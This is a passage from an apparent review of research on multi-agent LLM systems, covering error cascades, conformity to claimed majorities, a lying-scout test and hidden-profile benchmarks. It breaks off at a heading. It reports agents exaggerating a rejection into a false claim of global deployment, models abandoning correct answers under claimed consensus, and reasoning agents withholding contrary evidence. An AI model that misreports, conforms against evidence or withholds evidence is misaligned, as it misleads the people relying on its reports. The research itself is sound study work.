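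Let *p* be the precision, *g* the average gain from deleting a wrong message, and *l* the average loss from deleting a right one. The expected change for each flagged message is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is positive only when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

On BIRD, the threshold is 20.7 / (10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was only 1.7 points and the loss 25.4, so the threshold is 25.4 / (1.7 + 25.4), or about 94%. Deleting a wrong answer rarely led to a right one because the receiver usually failed those questions without the message too. The estimate is rough because the sender was wrong on only 16 of the 120 questions.

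The formula also explains why deleting every message is a bad idea. A checker that flags every message has a precision equal to the sender's error rate. On BIRD, the sender was wrong 61% of the time, just below the threshold, and deleting all messages lowered the score by 1.3 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the sender was wrong 13% of the time, and deleting all messages lowered the score by 21.8 points.

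The results were consistent with this when the researchers used a real checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare each message with the evidence. On BIRD, 92% of its flags were correct, and deleting the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 35% were correct, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. These changes are small, and the tests had only 150 and 120 questions, respectively. The formula also assumes that the right and wrong messages a checker flags are typical of right and wrong messages in general, which may not hold if the checker mostly catches obvious errors.

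Some messages with wrong answers are worth keeping. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineering problem in which a message stated the answer as 1.73 mm but contained a formula that gives the correct answer, 7.00 mm. A model that combined this message with four others, all with wrong answers, solved the problem in 13 of 40 attempts. Without the message, it failed all 20 attempts.

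Researchers retested 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful at first, and 34 helped again. At most an estimated 11 to 21 would have done so by chance. Because the researchers chose these messages for their apparent benefit, the result does not show how common useful errors are. Most of the evidence also comes from one model, Gemma. The retest result fits a finding by Gong and colleagues. When Kimi was the sender on LBMusique, its wrong-answer messages helped the receiver on 22 questions, and in 86% of those cases the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

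### How errors change along a chain

The simplest model of a chain of agents multiplies their reliabilities. If each of five agents does its step correctly 95% of the time, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). *Maat* (2026) cautions that this model is useful only as intuition, because it assumes that the agents fail independently. In practice, later agents reuse earlier results, so one early mistake can cause several more.

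*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) proposes a model in which the error also changes form as it passes between agents. In its example, a researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate an increase of 8.3%. A writer agent turns this into a sentence about "significant cost headwinds", and a reviewer agent, which has no source documents, approves the report as sound.

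To measure this, they altered 346 figures in the researcher's answers to 140 financial questions and let the other three agents continue. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. At every stage, the model GPT-4o looked for the errors by judging plausibility without the correct figures, and a program looked for them by comparing numbers with reference values.

| Stage | Form of the error | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
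|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw fact | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | Prose | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | Approved conclusion | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came at the first handoff, and the reviewer made little difference. At least one of the two checkers could still find about three quarters of the errors in the final report. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that a later agent dropped from the text, so dropped errors may account for part of the decline.

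In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a checking program at each of the three handoffs. The first caught 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. They subtract these rates from 100% to get the probability that an error escapes each check, and multiply along the chain:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The model therefore predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive. The measured figure was 16.2%, compared with 60.7% without checks. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to errors that the program missed because agents had rounded or reformatted the numbers.

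The multiplication has a more basic problem. Each factor should be the chance that an error escapes a check *given* that it escaped the earlier ones, but these rates are shares of all 346 errors. The three checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped all three, more than twice the product. Of the errors that escaped the first check, about 94% (23.1 / 24.6) also escaped the other two, so the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already flagged.

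For the same reason, the 89.3% does not show that prose hides nearly nine in ten errors. Only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the text by the third check, so a check that caught 10.7% of the original total may have caught more than 40% of those that remained. The table above is better evidence that errors become harder to find, and it shows a smaller decline.

Claims can also grow stronger as agents repeat them. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a case from the AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals and share a group chat. The charity Heifer International turned down a benefits eligibility tool the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents exaggerated this over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that the charity was deploying the tool globally.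 Opus had received its own rejection and understood it correctly, and its notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim.

This is only one anecdote, but it resembles the overrides in the controlled experiments because the evidence against the claim was in the agent's context. Even faithful retelling loses some information. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that longer chains distorted them more, although tighter instructions and less random output reduced the distortion.

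### Chains that reduce errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that chains can also improve an answer. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote an updated answer. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

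Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall because an agent can lower the hallucination score by removing claims, including true ones. The researchers followed claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35.2%, weakened another 19.4%, kept 21.3% as errors and made 7.3% worse. Agents deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases they "overcorrected", distorting or needlessly removing something true. A single agent that could retrieve documents did worse than the chain on hallucination, at 0.352, but better on accuracy, at 0.815.

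The last agent may also have scored better partly because it was a different model, which would make the fall in the score weaker evidence about chains. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's overall average is identical to the average for the third position.

A further test that varied the order of the models helps to separate the effect of the last model from the effect of the chain. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better), so the last model clearly matters. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first, so it did better when it could revise other agents' answers. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the chain.

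Hsu and colleagues also saw an effect shrink along a chain. In their three-agent chains, every agent had the same background evidence about an official, but only the first saw ten social media comments, most of them in favor of recall. The comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, a drop of 54% from first to third. When a receiver's own reading of the evidence differed from the verdict it was sent, it changed that verdict 42% of the time, usually moving it only part of the way toward its own reading. Receivers that ran on the same model as the sender repeated its verdict more often than receivers on a different model (76% against 53%). This is partly to be expected, since agents on the same model would tend to read the evidence in the same way.

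There is no agreed answer on whether a recall is justified, so this experiment measures influence rather than error. It also shows that influence can be hard to trace. Only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, but its judgment still shifted clearly when its explanation repeated none.

The three studies differ in several ways that could explain why errors persisted in one and faded in the others:

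| | Singh and Pawar | Jamshidi and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What later agents see | Only the previous agent's text | The question and all earlier answers | The background evidence and the previous agent's verdict and reasons |
| Source of the problem | Figures the researchers altered | The agents' own mistakes | Slanted comments shown to the first agent |
| Job of later agents | Calculate, write, review | Revise the answer | Judge the case again |
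| Outcome | 60.7% of altered figures survived without checks | Hallucination score fell by 36% | Shift in judgment shrank by 54% |

The most important difference is probably whether later agents have information that could reveal the error. Training gives models a good deal of information about photosynthesis, so a later agent can correct an earlier one without looking anything up. A writer agent that sees only an analyst's summary cannot check what Boeing spent. However, none of the three studies varied this factor alone, and all of them used simple chains. Networks in which messages can return to their sender may behave differently.

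The deployment agent in the outage is in much the same position as that writer agent, while the support agent has evidence against the false start time. But Gong and colleagues measured overrides in receivers that also had good evidence, so even the support agent might accept 13:05 after reading the incident notes.

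## When agents give way to the majority or to a trusted source

Agents sometimes defer to others, which means they form or change a judgment because of who holds it or how many do, and not only because of the evidence those agents supply. Deference is often sensible. The database agent in the outage had never seen the server log, so taking the start time from an agent that had read it was better than guessing.

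### Why following others can be rational

An agent can learn from another agent's judgment when that judgment rests on something the first agent has not seen. Suppose an agent has to choose between two equally likely answers. Its own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, and a colleague's separate evidence does so 90% of the time. The colleague is right and the agent wrong in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). The colleague is therefore right in about 79% of their disagreements (0.27 / 0.34), so the agent should switch to the colleague's answer when they disagree.

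Numbers can make up for quality. Suppose two colleagues, each right 70% of the time, independently give the same answer, and the agent's own evidence points the other way. The probability that the colleagues are right is

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.21 = 70%

When two colleagues disagree with an agent, one colleague's evidence cancels the agent's own, and the other's gives the agent a reason to switch. This holds only if the colleagues judged independently. If one merely repeated the other, there is one piece of evidence on each side and no reason to switch.

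### How an information cascade starts

In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how a group of rational individuals can ignore most of what its members know. In their model, individuals choose between two options one after another. Each has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees, and can see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. In the example used here, signals are right 70% of the time, and agents follow their own signal when the evidence is tied.

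1. The first agent follows its signal, so its choice reveals what the signal was.
2. The second agent makes the same choice if its signal agrees. If its signal disagrees, the evidence is tied and it follows its own signal. Its choice also reveals its signal.
3. If the first two agents made the same choice, the third joins them whatever its own signal. By the calculation above, they are 70% likely to be right even if its signal points the other way.
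4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have joined in any case, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice. It is in the same position as the third and does the same, as does every later agent.

If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one option leads by two. In any such pair, both agents are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. Since a split only restarts the process, the probability that a cascade is wrong is

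0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is 0.42⁵, or about 1%.

A 16% error rate is much better than the 30% of an agent on its own, but it stays at 16% however many agents join the cascade. If the agents instead reported their signals and went with the majority of those signals, five agents would be about as accurate as a cascade of 1,000. Eleven would be wrong 8% of the time, and 21 only 3%.

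A newcomer can easily overestimate the evidence behind a cascade. Ten independent signals favoring the same option would make the odds more than 4,700 to 1 that it is right. Ten agents in a cascade provide only two signals' worth of evidence, which makes the odds about 5.4 to 1. An agent whose own evidence is right 90% of the time should therefore go against all ten when its evidence favors the other option, but it will do so only if it realizes that most of them were following the others.

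### Cascades and conformity in people

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with students. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and a second urn held the reverse. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Each participant in turn saw one ball in private and then guessed the urn in front of the others. The ball pointed to the correct urn two thirds of the time, and participants earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the earlier guesses made one possible. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first draws happened to be misleading.

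Participants in this experiment had good reason to follow the others. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had studied a situation in which people seemed to have none. A volunteer sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but everyone else in the group worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Volunteers facing three opponents got 33.3% of those trials wrong, and larger groups had no greater effect, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Other accounts give 32% or 37%, since Asch ran several versions. Volunteers differed widely, and some never gave in.

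Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that one ally who gave the right answer reduced the error rate from about 32% to 5.5%. Psychologists have since distinguished informational conformity, where people follow others who might know better, from normative conformity, where people follow others to fit in or avoid standing out. Both can influence the same person at once.

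### A consensus that exists only in the prompt

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether a report that other agents agree is enough to make a model give up an answer it can find on its own. A single model read a prompt that described other agents and, in some conditions, stated their conclusions. The results therefore apply to written claims of consensus, and a live discussion might have a different effect.

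The model had to find an ID by linking three facts in a long system log. Every prompt also contained a wrong ID, presented as an unverified first guess. In the control condition, the prompt mentioned no other agents. In a second condition, it named one auditor, a model that would check the answer, but attributed no opinion to it. In the remaining conditions, it named two, three or five auditors and presented the wrong ID as their unanimous conclusion. Shehata and Li embedded the task in background text from GAIA (research questions), SWE-bench (software problems) and Multi-Challenge (conversations), but did not score those benchmarks' original tasks.

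| Model and background text | No auditors | One auditor, no opinion | Two auditors who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
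| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% |

Without auditors, the models adopted the wrong ID in at most 2% of runs, so including it in the prompt did little harm by itself. With two auditors, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 74% of runs on the SWE-bench text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted it without auditors and almost never did with them, which suggests that language models don't inevitably defer in this way.

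Shehata and Li conclude that the claimed consensus causes the damage, rather than the mere presence of an auditor. Eight of the nine rows support this. The exception is GPT-5.4 on the Multi-Challenge text, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt named one auditor with no opinion. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of those runs, so most of its failures were other errors.

They also argue that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right answer and then hid it to please the group. The evidence for this is weaker. With five auditors on the SWE-bench text, 37% of its answers were correct, and its reasoning averaged 3.56 on a scale from 1 (cites none of the facts in the log) to 5 (cites all three). If every correct run scored 5, the wrong ones could have averaged as little as 2.7. GPT-5.4 would then have typically cited some of the facts in the runs it got wrong, which doesn't show that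 it had solved the problem.

### Majorities when there is no right answer

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026 under a slightly different title), studied groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a randomly assigned option. The simulation then picked one agent at a time, showed it the others' current choices and had it choose again. Agents had no memory of earlier turns. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the prompts contained no instruction to agree or to follow the majority.

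For most models, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely follows the formula

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, *m* is 0.2. An agent then picks that option 50% of the time when *β* is 0, 60% when it is 1, and 77% when it is 3. A small majority stays about the same size when *β* is 1 and tends to grow when *β* is higher.

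In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while agents running on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed it strongly in groups of 1,000. These models are old, but *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports especially strong majority-following in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

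Following the majority was not a mistake in this experiment, because neither option was better. It may be useful when agents only need to agree on something, such as a file name. De Marzo told Öz that the results show only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation. They do not show how agents behave when the majority is wrong.

#### Majorities against a model's own leaning

A follow-up study used questions on which models do have a leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, most of them political or social. They added a term *h* to the formula for the model's own bias:

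*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

When *m* + *h* is positive, the agent is more likely to pick the first position. Suppose an agent leans toward the first position with *h* = 0.3. If 60% of the group holds the second position, *m* is −0.2 and the agent still favors the first. If 70% holds the second, *m* is −0.4 and the agent favors the majority's position.

Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The groups always settled on self-identification when they started evenly split, but nearly all settled on biological sex classification when 45 of the 50 agents started with that position. Groups running on the same model always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group can get stuck on the position its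 model disfavors in more than 60% of the pairs of opposing positions for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. In one experiment, 35 agents that never changed their position joined a group of 50, and the group switched sides. It did not switch back after the 35 were removed.

The researchers call such outcomes misaligned because the group went against its model's own leaning, whether or not the position it reached was harmful or false. The agents saw neither their own previous position nor any arguments, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum in models that offered it. The study therefore shows how models respond to a list of other agents' positions, but it is weaker evidence about whether an agent would abandon a view it had reached and defended.

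### When a majority is persuasive

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, returned to questions with right answers and adapted Asch's method to models that can read images. The models compared lines, colors or numbers of dots, and answered nearly perfectly when they saw no other responses. The researchers then added wrong answers from supposed participants to the prompt. Errors rose with the number of these participants, and some models gave the wrong answer almost every time. In a few larger models, the error rate leveled off after three or four participants, much as it does in people.

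Models conformed more on harder comparisons. For Qwen2.5 32B, the rank correlation between the difficulty of a color comparison and conformity was 0.97. One would expect this from an agent that relies on others when it is unsure. But a model's confidence in the right answer did not consistently predict how well it resisted conforming, so high accuracy in solo tests does not guarantee independence in a group.

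Disagreement within the group weakened its influence. Qwen conformed much less when 20% of the other answers were correct, and the effect almost disappeared when half were.

The content of the majority's answer matters too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed how often it preferred each word. It then chose between words in a multiple-choice version, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The table shows how much more often models chose that word over their favorite word when ten participants had picked it than when the models answered alone.

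| Word the participants picked | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A word the model often wrote itself | 49 percentage points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favorite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, moderately close in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

Even one participant shifted answers by an average of 22 points toward words that the model often wrote itself. With ten participants, the shift toward such words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of these words fit their sentences reasonably well, so the shifts are not errors like a wrong ID. The results suggest that current models give way most easily when the majority's answer is one they might have given anyway. The false start time in the outage is such an answer, because 13:05 looks plausible to an agent that has not seen the log.

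### Learning which source to distrust

A listener should give more weight to reliable sources, but it often has to work out which ones are reliable. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. In the experiment, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scouts, scripted agents that each report on part of the world. One scout lies about relevant facts at a fixed rate. The scouts' areas overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

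The researchers compared the listener with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts contradict the liar. The difference in performance between the two policies is how much a listener could gain by noticing the contradictions and acting on them.

Newer Claude models closed more of that gap. On the routing task, accuracy fell as the scout lied more often, but Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%. Anthropic reports that the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios. It tested only its own models, so the results don't show how other developers' models compare.

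The listener in the experiment deals repeatedly with the same scouts, an advantage that agents often lack. The log agent in the outage made a single honest mistake, so the others had no earlier errors to judge it by.

### Learning, copying and yielding

An agent that moves toward the view of others may do so for at least three reasons:

- **Learning from evidence.** The others supply facts, or they are in a position to know. The agent should then follow informed sources more than uninformed ones, and stop following a source that proves unreliable.
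- **Copying a conclusion.** An answer in the context makes the agent more likely to give the same answer, whoever it came from. Changing the name or description of the source should then make little difference.
- **Yielding to status.** The agent responds to the others' rank or group, or to the fact that they are watching. These things should then affect its answer even when they have no bearing on who is right.

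Measuring how far an agent moves toward the majority cannot distinguish conformity from sensible learning. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes conformity as giving the majority more weight than the agent's private evidence justifies. But its formula tests only whether the agent adopts the majority's belief more often than it would without the majority's influence. An agent that sensibly learns from two better-informed agents would also count as conforming under this formula.

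The lying-scout experiment is the best test of learning, because agents can only do better than trusting everyone by using evidence about the sources. De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless options, so their agents could not learn which option was better. Those agents must have followed the majority for another reason, such as copying or a tendency to coordinate.

The evidence for copying is mixed. When Gong and colleagues changed the label on a wrong message, the number of overrides hardly changed, as expected if the models were copying. But simple copying does not explain why Shehata and Li's models ignored the wrong ID until the prompt attributed it to auditors, or why Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's models ignored words that were far in meaning. Learning does not fully explain Shehata and Li's results either, because listing the same two auditors in the opposite order changed accuracy by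 up to 24 points, even though their agreement is equally good evidence in either order.

#### Tests of status and group membership

Soffer and colleagues tested the effect of group membership alone by using labels that gave no evidence of accuracy. They gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and described the peers as Blue too, and 4.2% when it described the peers as Green. The peers' answers were the same in every condition.

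People react more strongly to group membership. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which conformity was 58% toward the participant's own group, 8% toward another group and 32% without groups.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to 6.7% when peers had no labels. It also narrowed the gap between labeled peers, with conformity at 8.0% for Blue peers and 4.8% for Green. Gong and colleagues found reasoning a much less reliable defense. This may be because their senders gave arguments, while the peers in Soffer and colleagues' study gave only answers, which a model can more easily set aside once it has worked through the question.

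In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a correct ally from the same group as the majority did not significantly change conformity, whereas in Asch's experiments an ally reduced it. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other one, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% on average across three kinds of group. Bellina and colleagues got a result closer to Asch's. In their main test, which used no group labels, a few correct answers markedly reduced conformity.

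*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models conform more when their votes are public. The researchers asked six models to vote on whether a room should contain an apple or a banana, assigned each a private preference and told it that several colleagues preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. A fifth did so when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. The colleagues knew no more in the public vote than in the anonymous one, so learning from them cannot explain the difference. In a separate test, five of the six models conformed more when the prompt stated that the colleagues had already seen the room, as expected if the models were learning from their colleagues.

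Bellina and colleagues' results on rank are harder to interpret. Their models conformed more to scientists, police officers and judges than to unlabeled participants, and less to children and chatbots. Judges have no special skill at matching colors, which suggests that the models deferred to status. But adults may be more careful than children, so some of the effect could be learning from more reliable sources.

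Agents can also conform because they were prompted to. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents running on GPT-4o mini conformed 55% to 65% of the time despite having a different private belief. But they had been given the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in", so they may simply have been following instructions. Bito and colleagues' statements about publicity and evaluation are less direct, but a model could still interpret them as hints about how to behave.

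Someone could run a similar test on the outage by keeping the incident notes the same and changing only the agent named as the source of the start time. If the deployment agent still relies on 13:05 when the source had no access to the log, it is probably copying, and if it relies on the time only when the source has read the log, it is probably learning. If it relies on the time more when the source is a "senior" agent that has not read the log either, it is yielding to status.

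## Why facts known to one agent stay out of the decision

A group of agents can reach a false conclusion even if no agent states anything false, because each holds a fact that the others lack and nobody combines these facts. The hardest case is a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favor a wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by pooling the facts that each member alone knows.

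### Hidden profiles in human groups

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

In some groups, every member read all of this. In others, each member read only part of it, but the four together had everything. In one version of the split, each member saw two of A's good points and all four of A's bad points, but all four of B's good points and only one of B's bad points. B therefore looked better to most members.

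When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the facts were split, only 18% of 38 groups did. Discussion did not correct the first impression. In the split described above, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. The seven groups that chose A despite a split all had at least two members who favored A from the start. The researchers had warned the students that their colleagues might hold different facts, so the students had some reason to ask.

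Stasser and Titus attribute the result to two biases in what people mention. First, a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact known to only one comes up with probability 30%. Second, members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is usually a wrong one.

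Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 25 years of such experiments in 2012. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) reports their finding that groups discussed shared information more than unique information by two standard deviations, a very large difference. The groups were also eight times less likely to decide correctly than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

People in these experiments often have to rely on memory. Stasser and Titus, for example, took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion began. An agent still has its facts in its context when it speaks, so forgetting is less likely to explain why agents fail at the same kind of task.

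### A worked example: the evacuation

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles for agents, called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents act as leaders of a village and must decide where to evacuate. They share seven facts, and each also has one of its own:

| Who knows it | Fact |
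|---|---|
| All four | The route to West City crosses a bridge over the river |
| All four | The route to East Town goes through a tunnel |
| All four | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill |
| All four | Hotels in West City are ready with supplies |
| All four | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four | The school at North Hill is usable but lacks privacy |
| All four | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
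| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

North Hill looks like the worst choice based on the shared facts. The private facts reverse this, but only when they are combined in pairs. The river is already close to the bridge and the dam is about to release more water, so the route to West City will flood. The truck was heading to the tunnel and a fire has blocked it, so the route to East Town is closed. That leaves North Hill, where the driveway is still open.

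No agent can tell from its own context how much its fact matters. "The river is just below the bridge" may even sound reassuring. Pooling half the facts isn't enough. If only agents 1 and 2 share theirs, the group can rule out West City but will probably choose East Town.

### How groups of agents did on HiddenBench

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from studies of people and generated the other 57 with the model GPT-4.1. They kept a generated task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. This selection ensured low accuracy before the agents shared facts, but it did not determine their accuracy after discussion.

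Across 15 models, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, and GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion.

Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks they had written to 96 people, who discussed them in groups of four for up to 15 minutes:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
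|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between split and full information for people and 31% for the agents. The study used only three tasks and one older model, so this result is more a check that the tasks work as intended than a comparison of people and AI.

Some features of the setup discouraged sharing. Nobody told the agents that their facts differed, and they were prompted to keep each message to one or two sentences. Both choices contributed to the failure but don't fully explain it. On the same three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well short of 73.3%. Longer discussions did not reliably help. Accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20.

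Larger groups tended to do worse. GPT-4.1 agents were right 51.4% of the time in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. Part of this decline probably comes from the tasks. The instructions for generating them require every private fact to be necessary, so a larger group has to bring up more facts. If each fact has an 80% chance of coming up, all three facts come up 51% of the time (0.8³), but all seven only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The trend is also rough, because each group size had different tasks, with only five each for groups of five, six and seven. Groups of six did better than groups of five.

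### Whether stronger models do better

Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did on HiddenBench. GPT-5 models, for instance, reasoned well when given all the facts, but in groups they did not do much better than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini.

Anthropic reported a different pattern in August 2026. In its version, groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. It ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so the shared facts must have misled the weaker groups.

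Anthropic concludes that performance rises with model intelligence. Its result is good evidence against the view, which HiddenBench might seem to support, that better models won't help. But it supports the narrower finding that solo accuracy predicts group accuracy poorly, since models that were all nearly perfect alone ranged from 17% to 85% in groups. The evidence for steady improvement is also weaker than the evidence for one large jump, because only Mythos 5 did well, and something specific to its training could be responsible. The two tests also use different tasks and scoring, so Mythos 5's 85% is not directly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.1%.

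Mythos 5 was also the best at spotting the lying scout in Anthropic's other experiment. Anthropic points out that trusting others more readily helps an agent on one test and hurts it on the other, because the agent will accept a lone colleague's decisive fact but also a liar's report. A model that does well on both must be better at telling which claims deserve trust, not simply more trusting or more skeptical than the rest.

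In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran hidden profiles with nine models and found that groups gained more from discussion when the researchers switched off reasoning in the same model. Reasoning agents tended to share the evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence. They also adopted the majority's answer more readily. This finding is compatible with Anthropic's result, which compares different models, but it suggests that an agent can be good at solving a problem without being in the habit of sharing evidence.

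### Where a fact gets lost

A private fact can change a decision only if its holder mentions it and the others give it enough weight. In the outage, the support agent never mentioned that the first complaint came at 14:07, and the coordinator never asked about it. Even if that time had come up, the coordinator might still have preferred the log agent's time of 13:05.

#### Not mentioning it

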